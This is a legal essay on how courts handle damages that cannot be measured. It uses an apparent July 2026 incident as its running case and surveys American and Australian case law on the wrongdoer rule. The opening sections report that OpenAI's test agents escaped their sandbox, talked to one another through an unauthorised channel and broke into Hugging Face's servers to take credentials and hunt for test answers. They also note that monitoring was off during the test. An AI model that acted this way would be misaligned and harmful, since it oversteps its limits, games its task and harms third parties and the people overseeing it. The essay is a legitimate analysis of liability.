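# Uncertain damages and the wrongdoer: pricing AI incidents whose harm cannot be measured

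## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what a damages claim must prove

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another as compensation for a wrong. The party asking for the money, the claimant, normally has to prove both that the wrong caused a loss and how large the loss was. The size of some losses, such as harm to a reputation, may be impossible to prove, and the claimant would then receive nothing even though the defendant caused harm. Courts in several countries avoid that result with the wrongdoer rule, under which they resolve uncertainty about damages against the party whose wrong created it.

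The rule is much older than computers, but incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) make the problem behind it acute because much of the harm involves no direct expense. Customers may trust a company a little less, or a stranger may hold a copy of a password and never use it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer, instead of only answering questions. Some of the harm from the intrusion is easy to price and some is not, so the case helps show what a claimant must prove and where the evidence is insufficient.

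### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It intended to run the test, a benchmark named ExploitGym, in an environment without internet access. The models escaped that environment and looked for the answers. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

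OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test separately. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that month, and an internal research model, which did most of the damage.

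Hugging Face's engineers later recovered about 17,600 separate actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. These figures come from the company's timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. On 12 July, they gained administrator-level access to several clusters of servers and collected credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) across four regions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff identified the agents as the company's own on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

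According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which cites OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had complete control of at least one. They took credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging platform, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a related test. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read.

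*Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company found no tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces (small hosted applications) on its platform, and that it checked its published software packages and found them clean. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical account, said the agents sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

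OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, and the company paused some of its model training at what it describes as significant cost. OpenAI brought these losses on itself, and they are not part of anyone's claim against it.

### Four groups of harm

The most tangible harm is the cost of the response. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, began replacing many others as a precaution and brought in outside forensic specialists, while its own teams worked around the clock. Work of that sort produces invoices and timesheets. The company's disclosure contains no total, but an accountant with access to the books could arrive at one. Smaller costs fell on users, whom Hugging Face advised to replace their access tokens and look through their accounts for unusual activity.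 Few of them will have kept a record of the time it took. (A much larger sum has been in the news, the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide, but as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported, he wanted it for building cyber defences. It does not measure a loss.)

Harm from possible misuse of data and credentials is harder to measure. Somebody who copies a key may use it, sell it or forget about it. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew about, and the agents were looking for test answers, so perhaps nothing came of the copying. But some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset, where a stranger could have downloaded it, and nobody can undo the copying of four private code repositories. Neither company put a figure on any of this when it described the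 incident, and it is not clear that there was a loss.

Lost trust among customers would show up, if at all, as lost revenue, such as cancelled subscriptions or discounts to keep nervous clients, so it could in principle be measured. Hugging Face's disclosure includes no count of customers who left. It was published three days after the attack ended, when the company could hardly have had a count, and companies also have good commercial reasons not to publish one.

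Another possible harm, lost public trust in AI, has no figure and no obvious claimant. Axios ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of the field, and in late August more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. If people do trust AI less as a result, a hospital may put off buying a useful tool, a start-up may find investors harder to persuade, and many people may worry more, but none of them will have a record of the loss in their accounts. Anthropic and Meta, two of OpenAI's competitors, disclosed within weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, so even a perfect survey of public opinion would not show how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

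### Liability comes first

To recover damages for any of these harms, a claimant must first establish liability, a legal reason why the defendant should answer for them. Hugging Face has so far not tried to do this in court. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that Delangue had made demands of OpenAI instead of suing, including the release of the agent traces (the record of what the agents did and which systems they touched). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported that a public interest law group did sue OpenAI in California that September.

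An AI agent is not a legal person, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes, so it cannot be sued and civil liability has to fall on the people or organisations around it. The firm expects this to raise fewer conceptual difficulties than a prosecution would. Schneier, a security writer, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking statute. HSF Kramer found that the British equivalent fits the incident awkwardly, because the offence requires knowledge and intent, and it is untested how these apply to the operator of an agent that chose its own actions. Delangue has said he strongly believes there was no malice on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), but he could still bring a negligence claim, which does not require intent.

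To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it was careful. Courts have mostly limited strict liability to defective products and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. A claimant would then have to prove negligence in the company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Norms of reasonable AI safety are still taking shape, so courts have little to measure a defendant's conduct against.

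That would be a serious obstacle for many claimants, but Hugging Face would have an easier time than most because OpenAI has published much of the evidence itself. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent trading messages through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to the same channel, and they decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has also disclosed that the monitoring it applies to much of its other work was not running on this test, and that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This disclosure would be strong evidence for a claimant because it identifies a precaution and includes the company's own estimate that it would have worked in time.

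The obvious reply is that this argument relies on hindsight. Negligence law judges a company by what it knew or should have known at the time, and a monitor that OpenAI improved after July is a poor guide to what was reasonable in June. OpenAI's own accounts differ on this point, and lawyers would argue at length over the difference. Its blog post of 26 August concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report of the same day, as quoted by Axios, says only that they "could have".

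Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios, "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability." If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without reading the car's data. She also thinks the laboratories building the most advanced models are often best placed to carry the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share.

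An earlier article, Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), goes further by applying *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. An employer can avoid liability if the employee was on a "frolic", a venture of the employee's own. Lior argues that an AI agent has no frolics, even when it carries out its tasks in a misaligned way, because it exists only to carry them out. Its principal, meaning whoever had the most power to supervise and direct it, is therefore always liable for what it does. This holds even if the principal supervised it well, so the result is close to strict liability.

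The July intrusion is a hard case for this argument because some of the agents' recorded reasoning describes breaking into outside systems as beyond the scope of the task. A defendant would quote those lines to show a frolic (a departure from the principal's business). But the agents broke in to pass the test that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI had also designed, trained and operated them, so there is no other candidate for principal. Lior's reading seems the better one on these facts. No court is bound to adopt it, and HSF Kramer describes vicarious liability (liability for the acts of another) as untested for AI agents.

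Calo and Lior disagree less than it may seem, and mainly over how much work the claimant will have to do. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. Lior's red-light example is an inference of fault, which negligence requires.

California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has removed one defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of that argument in 2024, when Air Canada claimed that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity. AB 316 does not create strict liability. A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others, including the claimant, were partly at fault. OpenAI could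 therefore contend that it took reasonable care, or that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems contributed to the loss.

It also leaves an older obstacle in place. American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or to property. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California ruled against businesses near the leaking Aliso Canyon gas storage site, outside Los Angeles, that had lost income when residents moved out. Hugging Face is in a stronger position than those businesses because it could argue that the agents interfered with its own servers. A start-up that lost an investor because the public had become less enthusiastic about AI could not make that argument.

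European law offers Hugging Face little more. A new EU product-liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026, will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software. But the directive compensates individuals, not companies such as Hugging Face, and the research model behind most of the intrusion was never on the market.

### From causation to the amount

If Hugging Face establishes a breach of duty, it must next prove that the breach caused its loss. Under the usual test, it must show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is clear for the intrusion as a whole, since OpenAI accepts that its agents carried it out, but it can be harder to show for individual losses. On 10 July the agents gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the public internet. If the owner of one of them later discovers that somebody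 has misused the account, the culprit may be an ordinary criminal who found the same credential.

The loss must also be of a foreseeable kind, a requirement American lawyers discuss under proximate cause. According to HSF Kramer's summary, OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would act this way. Whether that helps OpenAI depends on how specifically a court defines the risk that had to be foreseeable, since hardly anyone could have predicted this chain of events. Lior argues for a broad definition, under which a jury need only find that the harm came from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against. She warns that a narrow definition would let AI companies always plead that the particular failure was new. Her argument is strong here because OpenAI would struggle to call the general risk of a break-in unforeseeable when it was testing how well its models break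 into computers, with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

The remaining questions are whether the wrong harmed the claimant at all (the fact of damage) and how much money the proved harm is worth (the amount of damage). Much of the law of damages depends on distinguishing the two. If a customer cancels a contract with Hugging Face and writes that the intrusion is the reason, that settles the fact of damage. The amount is still uncertain because nobody knows whether the customer would have stayed for another year or another ten.

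Both questions require comparing the claimant's actual position with the counterfactual, the position it would have been in had the wrong not happened. Damages are the difference between the two. As an invented example, suppose Hugging Face expects $10 million from subscriptions in a quarter and receives $9.4 million, a shortfall of $600,000. If a rival cut its prices in the same quarter and would have drawn away $400,000 of business anyway, the intrusion accounts for only the other $200,000. If serving those customers would have cost $50,000, the lost profit is $150,000. Only the $9.4 million is observed, and the other figures depend on estimates of what would otherwise have happened.

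Even invoiced costs must be compared with what Hugging Face would have spent without the intrusion. The company would have paid its engineers in July anyway, so their ordinary pay may not count as a loss unless the intrusion kept them from other valuable work. The stricter controls that the company installed afterwards left it better protected than before, and OpenAI would object to paying for an improvement. These arguments concern the amount of the loss, and nobody would seriously dispute that there was some loss.

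The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant bears this burden and must show that each element is more likely true than not. Unless a special rule applies, the claimant therefore loses if the evidence on any element is missing or evenly balanced. A user whose access token the agents copied can't prove the fact of damage without showing that someone used it. Hugging Face would be able to prove damage from its cancelled contract, but could still fail to prove the amount.

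The wrongdoer rule can resolve such gaps against the defendant, but only after the claimant has shown liability. A judge who used the uncertainty of the harm as a reason to find a wrong would be arguing in a circle, because the rule applies only once a wrong has been found. Where liability is strict, the word "wrongdoer" fits loosely even then, since the defendant may have done everything that a careful company would do. The rule comes in two forms. In the estimation version, a court accepts a reasonable estimate of the amount once the claimant has proved harm. In the presumption version, it assumes a fact or a value in the claimant's favour until the defendant disproves it.

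Suppose that Hugging Face has proved liability, causation and a real loss of customers, but no accountant can honestly say how large the loss is. Who should bear the loss? It seems unfair to leave it with Hugging Face because the amount is hard to estimate, since nobody would need to estimate what the company would have earned that quarter if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test. But caution also seems reasonable, because a defendant who must pay for every loss it cannot disprove has, in effect, unlimited liability.

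## The American rule: once harm is proved, the amount may be estimated

American courts began cautiously, requiring a claimant who wants lost profits (the money a business would have made but for the wrong) to prove the amount with reasonable certainty. Lloyd reported in *The Reasonable Certainty Requirement in Lost Profits Litigation* (2010) that every American jurisdiction has adopted this requirement, but courts have never really explained what it means. One Oregon Supreme Court justice admitted to having no idea, beyond assuming that it was less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

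Lloyd and Chase (2016) argue in *Recovery of Damages for Lost Profits* that judges already held juries to rigid rules before the nineteenth-century limits on damages, and that those rules left little room for lost profits of any kind. New York courts began to allow such claims by borrowing from French legal scholarship, and the certainty requirement developed alongside that change. Lloyd and Chase therefore call it a myth that the limits were a way for judges to rein in juries that had been free to award whatever they liked, as textbooks often say. If their history is right, the certainty requirement was a condition on a new kind of claim rather than a cut in what juries could already award.

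Guesswork was still a real worry. In 1812 Justice Joseph Story refused to base damages on the expected profits of a ship's voyage, because they depended on foreign markets, the season of arrival and the energy of the ship's master. Lloyd gives a modern example of how quickly errors in such guesses compound. Suppose a breach stops a company from making 100,000 units a year for four years, at a profit of $10 each. The loss is $4 million. But if each of those three figures could be 25% too high or too low, the true loss could be anything from $1,687,500 to $7,812,500. Lloyd also thinks that entrepreneurs make excellent witnesses and can persuade a jury that a long shot was certain to succeed.

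Under a strict standard, however, a company could crush a competitor so thoroughly that no record of normal trading survived, and then pay nothing. The Supreme Court had to deal with this problem in three cases under federal antitrust law, which lets a business injured by an illegal monopoly or conspiracy recover three times its loss.

### Kodak and the parchment makers

The claimant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Eastman Kodak Company of New York v. Southern Photo Materials Company* (1927) was an Atlanta dealer in photographic supplies. Kodak had a monopoly, and according to the complaint it had taken control of the dealer's local competitors and tried to buy the dealer as well. In 1910 Kodak stopped giving the dealer trade discounts, so the dealer could buy its goods only at retail prices and could not profit from reselling them.

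Nobody could know how much the dealer would have earned from Kodak's goods over the four years covered by the lawsuit. The dealer offered as evidence its gross profits on those goods in the previous four years, less an estimate of the extra cost of handling them. The extra cost was small because the business was running at only two-thirds of its capacity. Kodak objected that the dealer's business as a whole had lost money in the two years before the cut-off and made money in the two years after it. That was a fair point for the jury to consider, but it awarded the dealer $7,914.66, which the trial court tripled.

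The Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that a claimant needs only a reasonable basis for the calculation, even if the result is approximate, and that a defendant whose own conduct made the loss hard to measure cannot complain that the measurement is inexact. The trial judge had told the jury to leave out any part of the dealer's earlier profits that came from the monopoly. Otherwise the award would have compensated the dealer for losing its share of the profits from Kodak's wrongdoing.

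In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931), three established makers of parchment paper had conspired to drive out a newcomer. They sold at prices too low for a fair profit, then below cost, until the newcomer closed. It claimed the difference between the prices it had received and the prices it would otherwise have charged, and the fall in the value of its plant. The old prices were on record, but nobody could say whether they would have lasted. The plant had cost $235,000, and the newcomer's treasurer thought it was worth $75,000 after the closure. The trial judge pointed out to the jury that the treasurer was not an expert and had an interest in the result.

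The jury awarded $65,000 for both kinds of loss together, less than half the $160,000 fall in value that the treasurer's estimate implied, and the trial court tripled this too. An appeals court set the award aside. It thought that the newcomer would have failed anyway, through lack of capital or bad management, and that any loss on prices was conjecture. The Supreme Court restored the award because these were questions for the jury. It also drew the distinction on which the estimation version of the wrongdoer rule depends. The ban on uncertain damages applies to losses that may not have resulted from the wrong, but not to losses that certainly did and are uncertain only in amount.

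### *Bigelow*: two ways to estimate one loss

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures, Inc.* (1946) contains the best-known statement of the rule, and its figures show how an estimate works. The claimants owned the Jackson Park, a cinema on the south side of Chicago. Film distributors and cinema chains had conspired to control the order in which the city's cinemas could show new films. The large downtown cinemas showed each film first, and cinemas the conspirators favoured showed it after a gap. The Jackson Park could not show a film until ten weeks after its downtown run ended, however much it offered to pay.

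For several years the owners managed, because the favoured cinemas did not use every film and the Jackson Park could show the rest as new. Then Chicago's cinemas began showing two films at each performance. From July 1937 the favoured cinemas used nearly every film, so almost everything that reached the Jackson Park had already played elsewhere. The owners sued for their losses over the next five years. No one could know how much the Jackson Park would have taken in those years if it had been free to bid for films.

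The owners offered two comparisons. The first was with the Maryland, a nearby cinema that belonged to one of the conspirators and received films a week earlier than the Jackson Park. The two were about the same size, but the Jackson Park had the better location and equipment. After paying for films, the Maryland took $115,982.34 more than the Jackson Park over the five years. The second comparison was between the Jackson Park's own receipts before and after July 1937. After film costs and an adjustment for a discontinued promotion called Bank Night, they fell by $125,659. Neither figure deducts other running costs such as wages, presumably because the owners had to pay those anyway.

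| | Five-year total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall against the Maryland | $115,982.34 | about $23,200 |
| Fall from the Jackson Park's earlier receipts | $125,659.00 | about $25,100 |
| Jury's verdict, before tripling | $120,000.00 | $24,000 |

The jury most likely accepted the before-and-after comparison, as the appeals court concluded, and stopped at $120,000, the exact sum the owners had demanded. The judge had told the jurors to choose one method, and the comparison with the Maryland could not support that much. The figure is therefore probably not an average, although it is close to the midpoint of the two estimates. After tripling, the judgment came to $360,000.

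Both methods have a weakness. The before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else would have reduced the Jackson Park's receipts after 1937. The Maryland benefited from the conspiracy, so its receipts do not show what either cinema would have taken in a free market. The appeals court rejected the award for reasons like these. But the owners would have needed records from a Chicago without the conspiracy to remove these weaknesses, and because of the defendants no such records existed. The Supreme Court held that the wrongdoer must bear the risk of uncertainty that its own wrong created, a principle it traced back to the English case of *Armory v Delamirie*. Otherwise the worst offenders would be the least likely to pay damages, since they would leave the least evidence of their victims' losses. The court was also impressed that two independent methods had produced nearly the same figure.

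It still did not let a jury resort to "speculation or guesswork", even where the defendant had made a better calculation impossible. The jury may only make a "just and reasonable estimate" from relevant data. This limit can leave a claimant with nothing even when the harm is obvious. Lloyd describes businesses that sued because a telephone directory had left them out. Some customers must have failed to find them, but the businesses usually lost because they could not show how many. Hugging Face could meet the requirement by comparing its subscription revenue before and after July 2026, or by comparing itself with a similar platform that the agents had left alone. An executive's impression that customers had become nervous would not be enough.

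Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented in *Bigelow*. He accepted that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of uncertainty about the amount, but he thought the owners had not proved any loss. Without a conspiracy, each distributor might still have chosen, legally, to favour its own cinemas, and the Jackson Park might have had the same place in the queue. He wrote that the claimants in the Kodak and parchment cases had shown what they earned under competitive conditions, but these owners had not.

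Frankfurter was right that the fact of damage must be proved before the amount is estimated. His contrast with the earlier cases is less convincing, because neither of their baselines came from a properly competitive market. The Atlanta dealer had earned its profits while buying from a monopolist on the monopolist's terms, and the three parchment makers had been charging uniform prices before the newcomer arrived. The majority answered him on the narrower ground that the Jackson Park had been able to rent some films no one else had shown before 1937, and the conspirators' contracts then took those films away. That is enough to show some loss, even if nobody can describe the free market that would have existed without the conspiracy.

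### A drug that nobody had sold

Courts follow the same approach in contract cases, although they may also consider how badly the defendant behaved. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc.* (2015), the claimant, PharmAthene, had lost its share in a smallpox drug that had no sales at the time of the breach. SIGA, the drug's developer, was running out of money in late 2005. The two companies agreed on outline terms for a licence, and PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million while they discussed a merger. They promised that if the merger fell through, they would negotiate the licence in good faith on the outline terms.

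The drug then did well in trials. SIGA called off the merger and asked for $40 million to $45 million upfront, plus half the profits. The outline terms had provided for $6 million in licence fees, up to $10 million in later payments and a royalty on sales. The Delaware courts found that SIGA had acted in bad faith and that the companies would otherwise have signed a licence.

PharmAthene's expert valued the lost licence at $1.07 billion. He forecast sales of about 92 million courses of treatment over ten years at $100 each, deducted costs and SIGA's share, allowed for an 84% chance of success and discounted the result to its value in 2006. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, reviewed each assumption. He moved the first sales from 2008 to 2010, cut the forecast of military purchases by about half, and removed foreign sales and repeat orders. The final award was $113 million, less than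 11% of the expert's figure.

On appeal, SIGA argued that the judge had used the wrongdoer rule to punish it. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the judge had resolved doubts against SIGA only where SIGA's breach had caused them. Under a licence, PharmAthene would have run the drug's development and known exactly what it cost, so the judge resolved doubts about development costs against SIGA. The breach had not caused the lack of evidence about foreign buyers, so PharmAthene received nothing for foreign sales.

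This line is less clear than it looks, since with a licence PharmAthene would also have found out how many foreign governments wanted the drug. The distinction between fact and amount may explain the result better. PharmAthene had shown that sales to the American government were likely, and development costs affected only how profitable those sales would be. It had no good evidence that there would be any foreign sales. On this reading, a claimant must prove the fact of damage separately for each source of income.

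The court also held that SIGA's wilfulness could count against it, because a judge may accept weaker proof of the amount when a party's bad faith in negotiations has left the terms of a deal uncertain. It added that judges may not award punitive damages under the name of compensation, and that they should not examine the defendant's motives in every contract case. SIGA's conduct probably mattered more as evidence. It had broken its promise because it privately valued the drug at between $3 billion and $5.6 billion, which made it hard for SIGA to argue that the profits were imaginary.

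Justice Valihura, dissenting in part, thought the majority had lowered the standard of proof so far that it allowed speculation. In 2011 the same trial judge had found a lump sum too speculative and ordered SIGA to share its future profits instead. When he later awarded a lump sum, the only new fact was a government contract to buy the drug. She would have limited PharmAthene to the money it had spent in reliance on SIGA's promise, as courts in New York and California generally do when negotiations fail. The majority replied that this would be no remedy at all. Its argument was more persuasive on the facts, given SIGA's own valuations, but a standard that lets one judge reach both answers on nearly the same evidence gives companies little guidance.

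A court would have less reason to relax the standard of proof against OpenAI, since even Delangue sees no malice in its conduct. Hugging Face could cite the June security alert, after which OpenAI let the test continue. That is worse than inattention, but much less culpable than SIGA's deliberate breach.

### What the Restatements provide

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 352 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* bars damages beyond "an amount that the evidence permits to be established with reasonable certainty". Under the official comment, which adds the wrongdoer rule to this requirement, courts generally resolve doubts against the party in breach and may consider wilfulness when they decide how much certainty to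 require.

For torts (civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as negligence), the relevant provision is section 5 of the remedies volume in ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. In a 2022 draft, section 5 was headed "Reasonable Certainty". ALI's members approved the sections on either side of it that year, but not section 5. In 2023 they approved a version headed "Fact of Damage (Preponderance of the Evidence) and Amount of Damages (Reasonable Certainty)", which lawyers may cite as ALI's position until the official text appears.

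A preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, means more likely than not. The new heading therefore seems to reverse the parchment case, in which the Supreme Court required certainty about the fact of damage but tolerated uncertainty about the amount. The two are compatible if "reasonable certainty" means a sound basis for an estimate rather than confidence in an exact figure.

### Do the two rules contradict each other?

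Lloyd thinks the wrongdoer rule conflicts with the rule that lost profits must be proved with reasonable certainty. Every claim for lost profits depends on what would have happened without the wrong, and the wrong is always the reason nobody can observe it. Taken literally, the wrongdoer rule would therefore excuse every claimant from proving profits with reasonable certainty. In practice, Lloyd argues, judges first decide whether it is fair to award this much money on this much proof, and then cite whichever rule supports the answer. For many years the Texas Supreme Court relied on the distinction between fact and amount when it ruled for the claimant in a close case, and on reasonable certainty when it ruled for the defendant. In 1992 a majority of the court required reasonable certainty for the amount as well, but Lloyd doubts that this changed who wins.

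Another of his examples is a dispute over a twenty-year contract to buy electricity. The seller's expert put the loss between $417 million and $604 million, with $520 million the most likely figure. The trial judge awarded no lost profits, ruling that a gap of $187 million was too wide for reasonable certainty. Few businesses can forecast their profits more precisely than that over twenty years. An appeals court overturned the ruling, but only by classifying the loss as a type that did not require reasonable certainty.

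The best reply comes from cases that Lloyd himself collected. Virginia's highest court has held, in the same passage, that a claimant must prove her damages with reasonable certainty and that she need only supply facts that permit "an intelligent and probable estimate". Nebraska's has asked for a reasonably certain factual basis from which to compute the loss. Both courts require reasonable certainty in the evidence but allow the final figure to be approximate. In *Bigelow*, similarly, the Jackson Park's receipts were known to the dollar, and the doubt was about what they would have been without the conspiracy. On this view, the reasonable-certainty requirement governs the quality of the data, and the wrongdoer rule prevents the defendant from demanding more precision than its wrong has left possible.

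Lloyd accepts that this reading would reconcile the Virginia cases, but he still thinks judges choose their wording to suit the outcome. The reading also doesn't tell a company how good its data must be. Lloyd would have judges say openly what they are weighing. Their confidence in the estimate matters most, but they also consider whether some loss is certain, how blameworthy the defendant was, whether the claimant produced the best evidence available, how much money is at stake and whether there is another way to compensate the claimant. These factors would favor a modest claim with good records over a huge one based on projections, which roughly fits what happened to PharmAthene's billion-dollar claim.

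Some of the inconsistency may have a different cause. Miller (1932), in *Damages, Responsibility, and Loss of Profits*, argued that judges use the word "uncertain" for two separate problems: which losses a defendant should answer for, and how to value them. In one of his examples, a dog ran onto a racetrack and a jockey fell from his horse. The jockey was an apprentice, and his trainer sued the dog's owner for the prize money he had expected the jockey to win for him. The court called this loss too remote and uncertain. But if the jockey had sued for his own injuries, a jury could have used his average winnings to value them. The evidence was therefore good enough, and the trainer's claim failed because the law did not protect his interest against a careless dog owner.

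Miller found that courts hold deliberate wrongdoers responsible for a wider range of losses, and are stricter about claims against employers who are liable only for their employees' carelessness. When a supplier's employees delivered kerosene instead of petrol to a fuel seller, who unknowingly sold it on, the supplier had to pay for the spoiled fuel but not for the seller's lost goodwill, and better evidence of that loss would not have changed the result. Lior argues that OpenAI should answer for its agents as an employer does for its staff. That would make liability easier for Hugging Face to prove, but if courts still excluded lost goodwill in such cases, the company might recover only the cost of repairing its systems, however well it could document the customers it had lost.

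## The presumption version: value is assumed against the wrongdoer until disproved

In the American cases the claimant still had to supply the figures behind the estimate. *Armory v Delamirie*, the 1722 English King's Bench case that *Bigelow* relied on, gave the claimant more help. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and told his master that it came to three halfpence. The master offered the boy that much. The boy refused and asked for his jewel back, and the apprentice handed him the empty socket.

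The boy sued the goldsmith. The court held that someone who finds a jewel may keep it against everyone except its owner, and that the goldsmith was liable for his apprentice's actions. It then had to value stones that only the goldsmith could produce. Several jewellers testified about the price of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jurors that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was worse, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award that price, which they did.

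The presumption was narrower than that phrase suggests. The boy had proved that he had lost a jewel, the socket limited its size, and jewellers supplied a price. The court presumed only the quality, which the goldsmith could easily have disproved by producing the stones. Since he never did, the stones were probably good, and the presumption may not have been unfair to him.

### A hangar without a lease

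The defendant had hidden nothing in the leading modern case, the High Court of Australia's *Cessnock City Council v 123 259 932 Pty Ltd* (2024). The council owned a small airport in the Hunter Valley, north of Sydney, and planned to divide it into plots. It promised a company then called Cutty Sark a 30-year lease of one plot, which would start once the council had registered the division of the land. The council also promised to take all reasonable action to register the division by the end of September 2011.

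Cutty Sark spent A$3,697,234 on a hangar designed by an award-winning architect. Its own solicitor had told the council that a more modest building would cost about half as much and make the business more viable. The council could not register the plots without connecting them to the sewers, which would have cost about A$1.3 million, and it decided not to spend the money. Cutty Sark therefore never got the long lease it had hoped to borrow against or sell. It had tried adventure flights, an aircraft museum and corporate events at the hangar, but none made a profit. The council eventually took over the building for A$1, as the contract allowed.

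If the council had kept its promise, whether Cutty Sark earned its money back would have depended on whether the council found the funds to develop the airport, how many customers a busier airport attracted, and how the man behind Cutty Sark ran the business. The trial judge thought he was a speculator at heart. The failed businesses were a bad sign, but by 2014 the council was turning away about three inquiries a week for hangar space, and the lease would have run until 2041.

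The trial judge awarded A$1. She thought the breach had to make the loss impossible to assess before a court could presume that Cutty Sark would have recovered its spending. She also thought the weak demand and failed businesses would have rebutted the presumption anyway. The state's appeals court awarded the whole cost of the hangar, which came to about A$6.15 million with interest. All seven judges of the High Court agreed with that result.

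### How the facilitation principle works

Four of the seven judges wrote a joint judgment, which Australian lawyers call the plurality judgment even though four is a majority. In it, they set out a principle they named the facilitation principle because it makes the claimant's proof easier.

The claimant must prove the breach. It must also prove that it reasonably spent money in reliance on the contract and cannot get that money back. Finally, it must show that the breach caused or increased the uncertainty about what would otherwise have happened. This last requirement excludes some cases, such as a broken promise to take out insurance, where the loss is usually not uncertain because it is clear whether the insured event happened.

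The court then assumes that the claimant would have earned back what it spent if the defendant had kept the contract. The more uncertainty the breach caused, the more evidence the defendant needs to rebut this assumption. The court assumes only that the claimant would have broken even, so a claimant who also wants lost profits has to prove them.

The defendant can rebut the assumption wholly or in part. The council argued that it need only show some prospect of failure, and that Cutty Sark would then have to prove its loss without the assumption. The plurality rejected this because nearly every venture might fail, so the principle would be of little use. But evidence of a possible failure can still reduce the award. If a defendant proves a 10% prospect that the claimant would not have recovered its spending, the court takes 10% off, which for the hangar would have been about A$370,000.

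The council never asked for a reduction of this kind. It argued only that Cutty Sark would probably have recovered nothing. It called no witness who had worked for it when the parties negotiated the agreement, and it offered no evidence about how development would have affected demand. The plurality thought even the council's limited evidence might have supported a partial reduction, so arguing all or nothing may have cost the council a lot of money.

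The ordinary burden of proof, which lawyers call the legal burden, stays with the claimant throughout. Only the evidential burden, the need to produce evidence next, passes to the defendant. The plurality compared this to the way courts infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it. The inference helps the claimant prove its case but does not excuse it from doing so. If the defendant produces no evidence, the inference is enough. If the defendant produces good evidence, the judge weighs everything together, and the claimant's case must still be more likely true than not.

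This goes further than the American rule. In *Bigelow*, the jury could estimate the amount of damage only after the cinema's owners had proved some loss. The plurality described its principle as a response to uncertainty about the amount of damage, but the assumption also helped Cutty Sark prove that it had suffered any damage, because the breach cost it nothing if it would have lost all its money even with the lease.

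### Where the other judges differed

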